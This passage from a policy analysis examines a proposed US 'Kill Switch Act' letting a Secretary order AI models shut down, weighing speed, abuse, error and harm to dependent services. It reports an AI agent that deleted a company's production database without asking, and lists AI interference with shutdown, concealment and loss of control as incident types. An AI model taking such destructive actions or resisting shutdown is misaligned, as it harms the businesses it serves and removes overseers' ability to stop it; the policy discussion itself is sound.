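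The evidence on speed shows that firms act fastest when they know in advance who will send an order, what it will look like and which tool to use. A statute could specify all three, and its 90-day timetable for the rules would give developers a reason to rehearse.

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also argues that a regulator might need to stop several companies' models at once, and that no system exists for doing so. The bill would help only partly, because the Secretary could order only the firm involved in an incident to act. Competitors could keep running similar models until something went wrong with those too.

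### Abuse, error and disrupted services

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when a shutdown is justified. Lieu and Moran's bill clearly names the Secretary as the one who decides, but it is much less clear about when a shutdown is justified.

Only one of its four kinds of incident requires a minimum amount of harm. Interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment and loss of control all count, however little damage they do. Lieu's own article describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April and then admitted that it should have asked first. If the model behind it was large enough, an official could try to call the deletion a loss of control and order restrictions on a product with millions of users.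 The definitions could therefore cover fairly ordinary mistakes, even though they would not cover the June jailbreak.

The Secretary is a political appointee, and the government's treatment of Anthropic has already raised suspicions of retaliation. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* notes that a federal judge found the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company was likely unlawful retaliation for its speech, although an appeals court later let the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stand. If a week offline would cost a firm $140 million, an official could win concessions unrelated to safety just by threatening a shutdown order. The bill's main protections are a proportionality requirement, a report to Congress and review by the appeals court, but it sets no deadline for the report.

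An honest official could also be wrong. Anthropic complained in June that it had received only verbal evidence, and the bill does not require the Secretary to give a firm more than that. Requiring the Secretary to hand over the evidence with the order, or within a day of it, would not delay the shutdown and would make the 48-hour petition far more useful.

A shutdown could also harm people who depend on the model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what firms must be able to do, but does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders. Firms need only notify users as soon as practicable, so a hospital might not learn of a shutdown until its software stopped working. Switching to an earlier model would avoid much of this harm if the developer had tested the switch with its most important customers.

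Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate has the wrong focus and would rather see mandatory monitoring. He told NBC News, in remarks that Giella quotes, that there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down." OpenAI's experience in September partly supports him, since its staff took hours to review an alert and stop the run, while its switch works within seconds of a decision. The Kill Switch Act would give a firm 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. Unless officials heard about it some other way, a dangerous model could keep running for two weeks before they had reason to order a shutdown.
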